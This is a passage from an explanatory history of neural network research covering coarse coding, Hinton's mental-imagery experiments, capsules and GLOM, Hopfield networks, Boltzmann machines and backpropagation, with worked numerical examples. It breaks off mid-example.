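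accuracy ∝ n × r.

If the sheet is 1 metre wide and each circle has a radius of 10 centimetres, the strip covers a fifth of the sheet and contains about 2,000 centres. The code therefore changes about 4,000 times along the path, compared with 100 for the grid. Each active unit locates the dot only roughly, but about 300 units are active at once, and the dot must lie where all their circles overlap.

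In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder, whose cross-section grows as the radius to the power k − 1:

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1).

Describing a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers. For such features, doubling the radius of the receptive fields multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Neurons in the visual cortex often have large receptive fields. Hinton and colleagues suggested that these might help the brain encode exact position, although researchers had usually taken them as a sign that the brain was discarding it.

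The formula counts distinct patterns and assumes that every unit switches reliably. It also fails when features are close together. If several dots fall inside each circle, the same units are active for many different arrangements, so the circles should be no wider than the usual gap between dots. Neighbouring positions activate nearly the same units and so have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network. Coarse coding therefore suits cases where the right response to one position is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours, which is usually true for space but not for words.

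### The case for one unit per concept

Jerome Feldman, who had argued for single-item units in the 1981 book, and Dana Ballard, his colleague at the University of Rochester, made the case for local representation. They proposed one unit for each value of each property, so that one unit might stand for red and another for blue. Two concepts can then be active at once without being confused with each other, whereas two patterns over the same units would be. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton later told his students that local units are also easy to understand, code by hand and connect to any response.

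Word meanings seem to pose a problem for distributed representations. The spelling of CAT gives no clue to its meaning, and CAR means something unrelated, so a network apparently needs a separate unit for each word to keep them apart. Hinton and colleagues answered with a network in which each intermediate unit responds to a set of words, such as all those beginning with CA. An active unit supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and a feature turns on only if all the active units support it.

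Every feature of a cat passes this test. A wrong feature passes only if each of the active sets happens to contain some other word with that feature. If a fraction p of words have the feature, each set contains w words, and u sets are active, the chance of this is

[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

For a feature shared by 1% of words, with ten active sets of 50 words each, the chance is about 8 in 100,000. The network then needs only one intermediate unit for every five words. Willshaw's grid of switches had relied on the same kind of arithmetic.

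Hinton and colleagues also used the Boltzmann machine learning procedure to train a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings. The network had 20 intermediate units, one for every word, so it did not test whether distributed representations can work with fewer units than words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, and 83 of these errors were exactly the meaning of another word. Some people with brain damage make a related mistake, such as reading PEACH aloud as "apricot".

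Adding noise to the weights cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same accuracy, and it improved even on words left out of the retraining. Every weight had helped to store every word, so retraining on some words also repaired the weights for the rest, which would not happen in a network with a separate unit for each word.

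The chapter conceded that local units can generalise too if activation spreads, for example from the chimpanzee unit to the gorilla unit. Many units are then active for each concept, so the difference between local and distributed representations nearly disappears. The letter model had already used spreading activation to recognise strings it had never stored.

### Several things at once

A distributed network has more difficulty representing several concepts simultaneously. If chimpanzees and onions are two patterns over the same units, the network cannot hold both at once, and so cannot represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Local units have some of the same difficulty. If one set of units codes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position, two dots activate two units in each set, and the activity does not indicate which horizontal position belongs with which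 vertical position. This is called the binding problem. Giving every combination its own unit solves it but requires an enormous number of units.

Hinton and colleagues proposed a separate group of units for each role. For example, one group holds the pattern for the person who likes something, and another holds the pattern for what that person likes. An item's identity combines with its role to make a new pattern, and the sum of these patterns represents the whole. Given the whole and a role, the network can recover the full identity of the part in that role, then treat that part as a whole with its own parts.

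The machinery was a sketch rather than a working system, and it allowed only one structure of a given kind at a time. The chapter presented this limit as a point in the theory's favour, since people can hold very few such structures in mind at once. The theory also explained why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel thinks one thought after another. An advocate of local units could fairly reply that the theory had turned a shortcoming into a prediction after the fact.

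The same treatment applied to shapes. A face, for example, is made of smaller shapes, each with its own position, size and angle relative to the whole. Hinton had already run experiments on how people represent these relations.

### The cube on its corner

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what mental images are. Roger Shepard and his colleagues had found that people take longer to compare two drawn objects the further one has to turn to match the other, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. Others, including Minsky, thought a mental image was a structural description, a list of parts and the relations between them.

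*Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (Hinton, 1979) supported the second view. Hinton had done most of the work at Sussex. In the main task, people imagine a wire cube on a table, then mentally turn it until it balances on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. They mark the top corner with a fingertip and point to the remaining corners with the other hand.

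Hinton tried this on more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, and one got it right. Most pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up. There are actually six. Each edge rises a third of the total height, so three corners are a third of the way up and three are two thirds of the way up, forming a zigzag ring.

People did better with a structure of three joined edges that had to turn in exactly the same way, so the rotation alone cannot explain the failure. The number of edges cannot explain it either, since many people found an upright cube easier to imagine than those three edges. Anyone looking at a real wire cube sees at once that more than four corners are left. If a mental image were a picture held in the head, people should be able to inspect it the same way.

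Hinton's explanation was that people describe a shape relative to directions they assign to it, such as its top and bottom. They normally describe a cube as two squares joined by four upright edges. When it is balanced on a corner, they describe it as an upright tripod, an upside-down tripod and a ring of edges between them. Each description makes some facts obvious and hides others. People using the first description notice at once if the right angles are distorted, but those using the second can watch the cube being stretched from corner to corner without any stage looking especially regular.

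Shepard's results still needed an explanation, because it is not obvious why rotating a list of parts would take time. Hinton suggested that the description contains continuous quantities, such as the angle between an edge and the object's top-to-bottom direction, and that rotating an image means changing these numbers smoothly while the structure stays the same. He called the tasks demonstrations, which is accurate because he gave them informally and reported no counts except for the cube. They show that the effect is large but do not measure its size.

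### Comparing shapes with Lawrence Parsons

If people describe shapes relative to a frame of reference, they might be able to rotate the frame before they see the shape. In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Shepard told people the angle at which a letter would appear, but they still had to rotate the letter mentally unless they also knew which letter to expect. Koriat and Norman (1984) contrasted this result with a later one by Hinton and the psychologist Lawrence Parsons, whose *Frames of Reference and Mental Imagery* (1981) reported that knowing the angle did help when all the possible characters had a common structure, such as R, L and F, which have an upright on the left and strokes to its right.

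The experiment seemed to show that people rotated an empty frame. But Pinker (1984), in *Visual cognition*, pointed out that they might have rotated an image of an upright line with a few strokes attached, which the experiment does not rule out.

Pinker described another experiment by Parsons and Hinton, unpublished at the time. People saw two figures made of cubes, one 45 degrees to their left and the other 45 degrees to their right, and had to decide whether the figures were identical or mirror images. They could first turn one figure by hand to whatever position made the comparison easiest. If people represented each shape purely by its own axes, they would have no reason to turn it. If they represented it relative to the eye, they would turn it until both figures made the same angle with their lines of sight, which would leave the figures at right angles. If they represented it relative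 to the room, they would make the figures parallel. People made the figures nearly parallel, but turned slightly towards the position predicted by the eye-based account.

The experiments suggest that people use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself to assign it a frame of reference. How they choose the frame was less clear, because describing a shape requires a frame, but the best frame is often the one in which the shape looks familiar. Hinton (1981), in *A Parallel Computation That Assigns Canonical Object-Based Frames of Reference*, proposed a network that settles on the shape and the frame together, much as his thesis program had settled on all the parts of a puppet at once. In 1990 Zemel and Hinton, in *Discovering Viewpoint-Invariant Relationships That Characterize Objects*, described a network in which each half saw a different fragment of the same object. The two halves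 learned to produce matching outputs by representing what the fragments had in common, which was the position, orientation and size of the whole object.

### Capsules and GLOM

Hinton returned to frames of reference in 2017 with capsule networks, which he developed with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst. A capsule is a group of units for one kind of part, such as a mouth, in one region of an image. Its activity represents the part's properties, including its position and angle. Each active capsule predicts what the whole should look like, and a routing procedure connects parts to the whole on which their predictions agree.

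Hinton's capsules worked on small collections of images but did not scale up to larger ones. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) contrasted them with really practical ideas "which just want to work". He attributed the problem to having a separate capsule for each kind of part. A car headlight and an eye look alike, for example. If they share a capsule, it cannot predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate ones, the network cannot use what they have in common. This is very close to his earlier argument against local representation.

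The same paper proposed a replacement, an "imaginary system" called GLOM. Every location in the image has an identical column of units with several levels, which might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each step, the pattern at one level becomes a weighted average of a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, its own previous value, and the patterns at the same level in nearby columns, with more weight on similar ones. Neighbouring locations that belong to the same nose should drift towards the same nose pattern. The resulting island of matching patterns represents the nose, and no unit is permanently assigned to noses.

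Hinton opened the paper by citing the 1979 experiments as evidence that people see in this way. He had also worked out that people get the cube wrong by placing four corners in a square between a top and a bottom point. That shape is an octahedron, two pyramids joined base to base, and it keeps the fourfold symmetry of an upright cube.

GLOM has fared no better than capsules so far. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried a variant on objects made of ellipses. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still call a full implementation elusive. Their earlier version depended on a large network trained by other means, and its internal patterns became nearly uniform when they trained it directly to classify images. Their new design stores the relation between a part and a whole as an angle between two vectors, but they have left the measurements for a later paper.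 They also report that ordinary vision transformers do not form Hinton's hierarchies by themselves, although with enough training data such networks do well without them. The experiments may still be right about people, but so far they have not been much use for designing machines.

### Concepts in brains and language models

Later recordings tested the 1986 argument about single units better than was possible at the time. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to help surgeons find the source of their seizures. One neuron in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

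This is probably a sparse code, in which each concept uses a small share of the neurons and each neuron serves several concepts, even though it looks like local representation, with one neuron per person. The team could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so the neuron may well have responded to things they didn't try. And if only one neuron represented Aniston, an electrode would have had almost no chance of finding it.

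In language models, a single unit often responds to a mix of unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to re-express a model's activity as a much larger set of features, with few active at a time. Many of these features matched recognisable concepts. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the team replaced them with features for California, it answered Sacramento.

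Each feature is a pattern over many units, and each unit contributes to many features. The model can represent more concepts than it has units because only a few concepts are present at any moment, the same condition that Hinton and colleagues had set for coarse coding. But the second network reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and some of the features it finds may reflect how the researchers trained it.

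## The Boltzmann machine, 1979–1985

How well a distributed representation works depends on its patterns, which a person had to choose in the early models. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had met at the 1979 workshop in San Diego, worked out Hinton's first general method for training a network to find its own patterns.

Sejnowski had trained as a physicist, and John Hopfield supervised his doctorate. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Sejnowski says his chapter in the workshop's book grew out of his thesis, and that he later worked in Steve Kuffler's neurobiology laboratory at Harvard. By 1983 he was at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, and Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon had built up the symbolic approach. In his Nobel Prize interview, Hinton says he and Sejnowski contributed equally and neither would have reached the theory without the other.

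### Hopfield's network

Their method built on a memory network that Hopfield (1982) described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Large collections of simple parts can behave in ways that no single part does, as when many atoms line up to produce magnetism. Hopfield asked whether memory could arise from neurons in a similar way.

In his network every unit can influence every other, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. (In Rosenblatt's perceptron, signals travelled only forwards.) A unit is either on, written +1, or off, written −1. At random moments it adds up its weighted inputs, then switches on if the sum is positive and off if it is negative. To store a memory, the network adds 1 to the weight between any two units that are in the same state in that memory, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. With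 several memories the changes add up:

w_ij = sum over memories of (state of unit i × state of unit j).

Hopfield's main contribution was to give every overall state of the network a single number, its energy:

energy = −(sum over all pairs of w_ij × state of i × state of j).

Suppose four units store the memory + + − −. The weights are +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs. In the stored state all six pairs agree with their weights, so the energy is −6. If the network starts with unit 2 wrongly off, three pairs agree and three do not, and the energy is 0. Unit 2 then receives +1 from each of the other units, because units 3 and 4 are at −1 and their weights to unit 2 are also −1. It switches on, and the energy falls to −6. The other units' inputs already match their states, so nothing else changes.

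When the weights are symmetric, a unit that follows this rule never raises the energy. The network therefore settles into an attractor, a state in which switching any single unit would not lower the energy. If the energy is pictured as a landscape, each memory lies at the bottom of a valley, and recall consists of rolling downhill from wherever the network starts. In Hopfield's example, the second author and the year of a physics article should be enough to recover the full reference. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts that he borrowed the mathematics from the theory of spin glasses, metals whose atoms act as tiny magnets. The atoms' influences on one another conflict, so they have many stable arrangements.

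Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units. With 100 units and five random memories, nearly every memory was stable. With 15 memories, about half drifted to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. The limit was about 0.15 memories per unit. Adding more memories eventually made all of them irretrievable unless the network had some way to forget, such as capping each weight at 3 in either direction so that new memories gradually overwrote old ones.

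### False memories and dreaming

Even below that limit, the network has attractors other than the stored memories. With 30 units and five memories, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in a stored memory or its exact opposite, which the storage rule also makes stable. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

In *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983), Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer traced one kind of false memory to combinations of three real ones. A network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also recall "Walter, grey". It recalls Walter rather than Harold because Walter appears in two of the three memories. White and black are opposite patterns over the same units, so they cancel out, leaving grey as the colour.

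To fix this, they started the network in a random state, let it settle, and then applied the storage rule in reverse at one hundredth of its normal strength. Deep valleys are usually wide too, so the network settles in them most often and the reversed rule makes them shallower by the largest amount. In a network of 32 units with five memories, the easiest memory to reach was at first three times as accessible as the hardest. This unlearning cut the ratio to 1.4, and the network also ended up in false memories less often. Too much unlearning would destroy the real memories as well.

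Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Graeme Mitchison had reached the same idea independently from biology. Their article, *The function of dream sleep* (1983), appeared in the same issue of *Nature*. They reasoned that a cortex that stores memories on top of one another will develop unwanted patterns of activity. An overloaded network might produce bizarre associations, give the same response to everything, or respond to inputs it should ignore. To remove these patterns, the brain could shut off its inputs and outputs, stimulate itself at random, and weaken the connections that produced the resulting activity.

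This sounded to them like rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, in which most vivid dreams occur. The muscles are relaxed, the cortex is as active as in waking life, and the brain stem sends it bursts of unspecific stimulation. The theory, which Crick and Mitchison summed up as "We dream in order to forget," would explain why people forget nearly all their dreams and why newborn babies, whose brains are rapidly making new connections, may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep.

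They learned of Hopfield's results after submitting their article, repeated the simulations and confirmed the general conclusions. The simulations show that unlearning helps a very idealised network, but they are not evidence that sleeping brains do it, and the facts about REM sleep also fit other theories. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists several proposed since, including that sleep scales down the connections between neurons and that dreams stop the brain from fitting its experience too closely. Unlearning has been more successful as a technique for artificial networks. *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories*, from Bell Laboratories, showed that it substantially increases how much information a network can store. Physicists are still working on variants, as in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026).

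### Units that fire at random

Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to use such a network for perception. A memory network should settle into the nearest energy valley, because that is the memory most like the starting state. When a network interprets an image, the energy measures how badly an interpretation fits the evidence, so the network should find the deepest valley.

*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gave the fullest early account. David Ackley was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. As in Hinton's thesis, each unit stands for a hypothesis, which the network accepts by turning the unit on. The thesis program did not allow the logical relations between hypotheses to be violated. In a Boltzmann machine, each weight is a weak constraint, which the network can violate by incurring a penalty. This suits vision, where even the best interpretation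 often violates some constraints.

From here on a unit's state s is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so a weight counts only when both its units are on. With a threshold θ for each unit,

energy = −(sum over all pairs of w_ij × s_i × s_j) + (sum over all units of θ_i × s_i).

A unit can work out for itself how much the energy would fall if it were on instead of off. This energy gap is just its total weighted input minus its threshold. A Hopfield unit turns on whenever the gap is positive, so the network can never climb out of a shallow valley. In the new network the unit turns on at random, with

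probability of turning on = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)).

T acts as a temperature. With a gap of 2, a unit turns on almost always at a temperature of 0.25, 88% of the time at 1, and only 62% of the time at 4, which is not far from chance. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes Hopfield's.

At high temperatures the network moves freely between valleys, but their depth has little effect on which one it occupies. Low temperatures favour deep valleys, but the network may take a very long time to reach one. Ackley and colleagues therefore started hot and cooled gradually, as metalworkers do when they anneal metal. While hot, the network finds a broadly good region, and as it cools, smaller and smaller differences in energy affect its state. Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues had just shown that this method works well for hard problems such as dividing up a graph. It fails when the best solution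 lies at the bottom of a deep, narrow valley far from other good ones.

Held at a fixed temperature, the network never comes to rest. It does approach thermal equilibrium, in which the probability of each overall state stops changing. Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Nobel Prize, suggests picturing a huge number of copies of the same network, each making its own random choices. At equilibrium individual copies keep changing state, but the fraction of copies in any given state stays the same. The ratio of the probabilities of two states A and B then depends only on their energies:

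P(A) / P(B) = e^((energy of B − energy of A)/T).

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and the machine takes its name from it.

The network has visible units, which receive the data, and hidden units, which interpret them. In his lecture, Hinton illustrates this with a line drawing of a solid object. A line on paper could be the image of many edges in space, because the drawing doesn't show how far away each end is. Each visible unit stands for a possible line, and each hidden unit for a possible edge. Hidden units inhibit one another if their edges would produce the same line, and support one another if their edges meet at a right angle. When the drawing fixes the states of the visible units, the hidden units settle into states that represent a plausible three-dimensional object. Hinton and Sejnowski wanted the network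 to learn such relations from its data.

### The learning rule

When a network with hidden units makes a mistake, nothing in the data indicates which weight is to blame. Ackley and colleagues considered this the problem that had finished off perceptrons. They got round it by training the network to imitate its data. If the network runs freely, with nothing fixing its visible units, it produces patterns of its own. Training should make it produce each pattern as often as the pattern occurs in the data. Their measure of the mismatch is

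G = sum over visible patterns of P × ln(P / P′),

where P is the pattern's probability in the data and P′ its probability when the network runs freely. G is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

The Boltzmann distribution makes it easy to work out how one weight affects G. Raising w_ij a little lowers the energy of every state in which units i and j are both on, so those states become more probable. But the probabilities of all states must still add up to 1, so each also loses a share that depends on how often the two units are on together when the network runs freely. These two effects give

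change in w_ij = ε × (p_ij − p′_ij),

where ε sets the size of the step, p_ij is the probability that both units are on when data fix the visible units, and p′_ij is the same probability when the network runs freely. Both measurements have to be made at equilibrium. The rule also covers hidden units. For any given visible pattern, the hidden units take up their states with the same probabilities whether the data imposed the pattern or the network arrived at it by itself.

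The best value for each weight depends on all the others, so Ackley and colleagues were surprised that the rule needs only the activity of the two units that the weight connects. Hinton explains in the lecture that the difference between the two measurements contains all the information about the rest of the network needed to adjust the weight.

Hinton calls the two phases waking and sleeping. In the waking phase the network strengthens connections between units that are on together, and in the sleeping phase it weakens them, which is unlearning. Hinton and Sejnowski presented their method at conferences in the first half of 1983, shortly before the two *Nature* articles appeared, and the 1985 paper acknowledges discussions with both Crick and Hopfield. In Hopfield's version, somebody had to decide when to stop unlearning before the real memories disappeared. The Boltzmann machine fixed this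 weakness because the weakening balances the strengthening once the patterns the network generates on its own match its data, and on average the weights stop changing.

### One step for two units that agree

Take two visible units and no hidden ones. In the data they always agree, so they are both on half the time and both off the other half. The weight and thresholds start at 0 and the temperature is 1. Running freely, the network visits all four possible states equally often, so both units are on 25% of the time. With ε = 1,

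change in weight = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The state with both units on now has an energy of −0.25, and the other three still have an energy of 0. The probability that both units are on is e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + 3), or 30%.

| State | In the data | Running freely, before the step | Running freely, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Only the first on | 0% | 25% | 23% |
| Only the second on | 0% | 25% | 23% |
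| Both off | 50% | 25% | 23% |

The units now agree 53% of the time instead of 50%, but each is also on 53% of the time, which is slightly too often. A threshold acts like a weight from an imaginary unit that is always on, so the same rule applies to it, and the next step raises both thresholds to correct this. Eventually the network might reach a weight of 10 and thresholds of 5. The energy is then 0 when both units are on or both are off, and 5 when only one is on, so the units agree 99.3% of the time.

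Two units in a Boltzmann machine can never agree all the time, because a state has zero probability only if its energy is infinite, which would take infinite weights. To stop the weights from growing without limit, Ackley and colleagues occasionally flipped some units in the training patterns at random, so that no pattern had zero probability.

A weight between two visible units can make them agree, but some regularities need a hidden unit. For example, with three visible units, pairwise weights alone cannot ensure that the number of active units is always even. A perceptron with limited tests could not solve this kind of problem either.

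### The encoder experiments

To test whether hidden units would organise themselves, Ackley and colleagues chose a task with a known best solution. Two groups of visible units have to communicate through a smaller group of hidden units. In the smallest version, each visible group has four units and there are two hidden units between them. In every training pattern, one unit is on in the first group and the corresponding unit is on in the second. The two groups are not directly connected to each other, so the hidden units must carry the information. Two hidden units have exactly four patterns (both on, both off, or only one or the other on), and the network must use a different one for each training pattern. All weights start at zero, so nothing determines in advance which hidden pattern will represent which training pattern.

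Learning usually went through three phases. First, the units within each visible group came to inhibit one another, so that only one was active at a time. This left 16 likely patterns out of the 256 possible over the visible units. Then the hidden units developed connections to both groups, typically with some codes standing for two messages and others unused. In the last and longest phase, the network resolved these conflicts. Two visible units with the same code tended to come on together when the network ran freely, although they never did so in the data. The learning rule therefore made them inhibit each other, which pushed their codes apart.

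| Network (visible, hidden, visible) | Runs | Result | Median learning cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 250 | Four different codes every time | 110 (longest run 1,810) |
| 4-3-4 | 200 | Four codes, each differing from the others in at least two hidden units | 270 (longest run 1,090) |
| 8-3-8 | 20 | All eight codes in 16 runs, seven codes in the other 4 | 1,570 for all eight, 210 for seven |

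With a spare hidden unit, the network always went on to spread its codes further apart, though the task did not require this. A larger network, with 40 units in each visible group and 10 hidden units, learned to complete 98.6% of patterns correctly from one half. It had to be cooled slowly to do this, and made more errors when cooled faster. Ackley and colleagues noted that people also trade speed for accuracy, and that some of the better models of human reaction times used similar mathematics.

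The hidden units found efficient codes from examples alone. Hinton had been looking for a procedure that could do this since his time in Edinburgh. But the problems were tiny and training took a lot of computation. The smallest network settled 16 times in each learning cycle, eight times with data and eight without, so a typical run needed about 1,800 settlings to learn four two-digit codes. Ackley and colleagues admitted that the algorithm was "very slow". They thought it would suit large networks with plenty of spare units, where many different solutions are good enough, but they could not test this properly on their computers.

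### Was this how the brain learns?

In his Nobel interview, Hinton says he and Sejnowski found the Boltzmann machine's learning algorithm so elegant that they were convinced it was how the brain works. They expected a Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for it and agreed to split the money if only one of them won. Hinton gave up his role as an editor of the San Diego group's book, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, to concentrate on the Boltzmann machine.

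Hinton and Sejnowski had stronger reasons than elegance to think the brain might learn like a Boltzmann machine. The learning rule adjusts each connection using only the activity of the two units it joins, which a connection in the brain could plausibly respond to. The units also behave the same way in both phases of learning. Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass that carries a different kind of signal, which Hinton still considers biologically implausible. The theory also suggested a purpose for dreams. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, argued more generally that the brain gets its power from working in parallel and not from the speed of its parts.

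The most damaging objection to the Boltzmann machine was that it learned slowly. The network has to approach equilibrium again and again, and each weight change depends on the difference between two noisy measurements. As training succeeds, the difference shrinks, so the network must average over more samples to detect it. In the 2024 lecture, Hinton says that Boltzmann machines "are too slow".

Symmetric weights are unrealistic too. If one neuron connects to another, the second need not connect back, let alone with equal strength. Hopfield had already tested one-way connections in his memory network. The network made more errors but still settled into stable states, so the theory could still hold with some asymmetry. But without exact symmetry, the network is not guaranteed to have an energy, and the learning rule depends on that energy. Ackley and colleagues wrote that they could relax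 the assumption of symmetry, and gave the details in a longer report.

The free-running phase raises a further difficulty because the same joint activity must strengthen a connection in one phase and weaken it in the other. Every connection in the brain therefore needs a signal for which phase it is in. Sleep is an obvious candidate, but people sleep about once a day, whereas the simulations alternated between the phases on every learning cycle. A network that strengthened its connections all day and corrected them only at night might drift a long way before each correction.

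### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Leaving out most of the connections made the Boltzmann machine practical. Ackley and colleagues acknowledged that Paul Smolensky, a member of the San Diego group, had independently developed a network of random units in work from 1983. In the version he published in 1986 as harmony theory, connections run only between a visible layer and a hidden layer. His "harmony" is energy with the sign reversed. Hinton later studied the same design under the name restricted Boltzmann machine.

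Two visible units that always agree can no longer have a direct connection, but one hidden unit can make them agree. Suppose the hidden unit has a weight of 10 to each visible unit and a threshold of 10, and each visible unit has a threshold of 5. When the hidden unit is on, each visible unit has an energy gap of 5 and is on 99.3% of the time. When the hidden unit is off, the gap is −5 and each visible unit is off 99.3% of the time.

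The restriction greatly simplifies the waking phase. Once data fix the visible units, no hidden unit's input depends on another hidden unit, so a single simultaneous update brings them all to equilibrium. The sleeping phase still requires many alternating updates of the two layers.

In 2002 Hinton, in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, found a way to cut this short. He treated the network as a group of experts, one for each hidden unit, whose probabilities for the data are multiplied together. The method, contrastive divergence, starts the sleeping phase from the data instead of from a random state. The network updates the hidden units from a training pattern, uses them to update the visible units, which gives a reconstruction of the pattern, and then updates the hidden units once more. The weight change is

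ε × (how often both units are on with the data − how often both are on with the reconstruction).

In the example above, a pattern with both visible units on almost certainly turns on the hidden unit, which turns both visible units back on. The reconstruction matches the data, so the weights hardly change. If the weights were poor, the reconstruction would drift away from the data, and the rule would raise the energy of the states it drifted towards.

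Contrastive divergence no longer follows G exactly. It also explores only the neighbourhood of the data, so a false memory, a deep valley far from any training pattern, can survive. Hopfield's unlearning avoided this problem because it started from random states and so found false memories wherever they were. Hinton's lecture nevertheless describes contrastive divergence as working well in practice.

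Netflix combined restricted Boltzmann machines with other methods to predict which films its customers would like. But these machines have only one layer of hidden units, so they cannot build up features in stages, as recognising words or objects requires. Hinton got round this in 2006 by training restricted machines one on top of another.

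## Backpropagation, 1981–1986

While Hinton and Sejnowski worked on the Boltzmann machine, Rumelhart found a much faster way to train hidden units. His method, backpropagation, measures how wrong a network's outputs are, then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributes to the error. Nearly all of today's AI systems learn this way.

### The delta rule and gradient descent

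Rumelhart started from the Widrow–Hoff rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the sending unit's activity. Psychologists called it the delta rule, because the error is the difference between the desired output and the actual one. They also knew an equivalent rule from animal research, where Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed in 1972 that an animal in a conditioning experiment learns in proportion to how much the outcome surprises it.

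Hinton's contribution was a suggestion about where such a rule should come from. He told Patel, in *Geoffrey Hinton on the algorithm powering modern AI*, that he encouraged Rumelhart to start from an objective function, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and to derive the rule by gradient descent. For a given training example, the usual choice is

E = ½ × sum over output units of (desired output − actual output)².

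If E is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each weight is a direction, gradient descent means finding the slope in every direction and taking a small step downhill:

change in weight = −η × (how fast E rises as the weight rises).

For a unit whose output is its weighted sum, this gives the delta rule. Raising a weight by a tiny amount raises the output by that amount times the sending unit's activity. E then falls by the change in output times the difference between desired and actual output. Without hidden units, the error surface is a single bowl, so small enough steps always lead to the bottom.

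Hinton says that, at the time, researchers who thought about learning in the brain did not usually derive their rules by working out how each weight affects a quantity to be minimised. Engineers did, and Widrow and Hoff had set out to minimise a squared error. Hinton and Sejnowski took the same approach with the Boltzmann machine, working out how each weight affects G. The method also covers hidden units, which the delta rule cannot train. E depends on every weight in the network, so you can always ask whether raising a particular weight would make E larger or smaller.

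McClelland likewise told Stanford HAI that Hinton proposed minimising an error and that Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error signal backward to the lower layers. Hinton dates the work to early 1982, and according to his curriculum vitae, he was in San Diego from January to June of that year. The third member of the team was Ronald Williams, a mathematician in the San Diego group.

### Sending the error backward

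Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave the full derivation. They first had to replace the all-or-none unit. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and there is no slope to follow. Units that simply put out their weighted sum have a slope, but several layers of them can do no more than one layer. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve:

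output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total input)).

The total input is the weighted sum plus a bias, which works like a threshold with the opposite sign. The curve that converts this input to the unit's output also gives the probability of a Boltzmann unit turning on at a temperature of 1, but here the unit outputs the value itself, with no randomness. The slope of the curve is output × (1 − output), which is greatest when the output is 0.5 and almost zero when it is near 0 or 1.

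Take a network with inputs x, one layer of hidden units with outputs h, and output units with outputs y and desired outputs d. The forward pass computes h from x, and then y from h. The backward pass starts at the output units and gives each one an error signal, δ, which is how fast E falls as the unit's total input rises:

δ of an output unit = (d − y) × y × (1 − y).

The first factor is how fast E falls as the output rises, and the rest is how fast the output rises with the total input. A weight w from a hidden unit affects the total input in proportion to h, so

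change in w = η × δ of the output unit × h.

A hidden unit has no desired output, but it affects E only through the output units it feeds. If h rises slightly, the total input of each output unit changes by w times as much, and E responds at the rate given by that unit's δ. Adding up these effects and multiplying by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve gives

δ of a hidden unit = h × (1 − h) × sum over output units of (w × δ of the output unit).

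The weights leading into the hidden unit then follow the same rule as before:

change in weight = η × δ of the hidden unit × x.

If there are more layers, the hidden units' error signals are used to compute those of the layer below. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The obvious alternative is to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and measure the change in the error E, which takes a separate run for every weight in the network.

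### One update on a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit, with no biases. The first input is 1, the second is 0, and the desired output is 1. The weights from the first input are 1 to A and 0 to B. The weights to the output unit are 1 from A and −2 from B.

In the forward pass, A's total input is 1, so its output is 0.731. B's total input is 0, so its output is 0.5. The output unit receives 0.731 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.269 and outputs 0.433, which is too low. E is ½ × 0.567² = 0.161.

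In the backward pass, the error signals are

- output unit: 0.567 × 0.433 × 0.567 = 0.139
- hidden unit A: 0.731 × 0.269 × 1 × 0.139 = 0.027
- hidden unit B: 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) × 0.139 = −0.070.

B's signal is negative because B lowers the output, so E would fall if B were less active. It is also larger in magnitude than A's because B has a stronger connection to the output. With η = 1, the weights change as follows.

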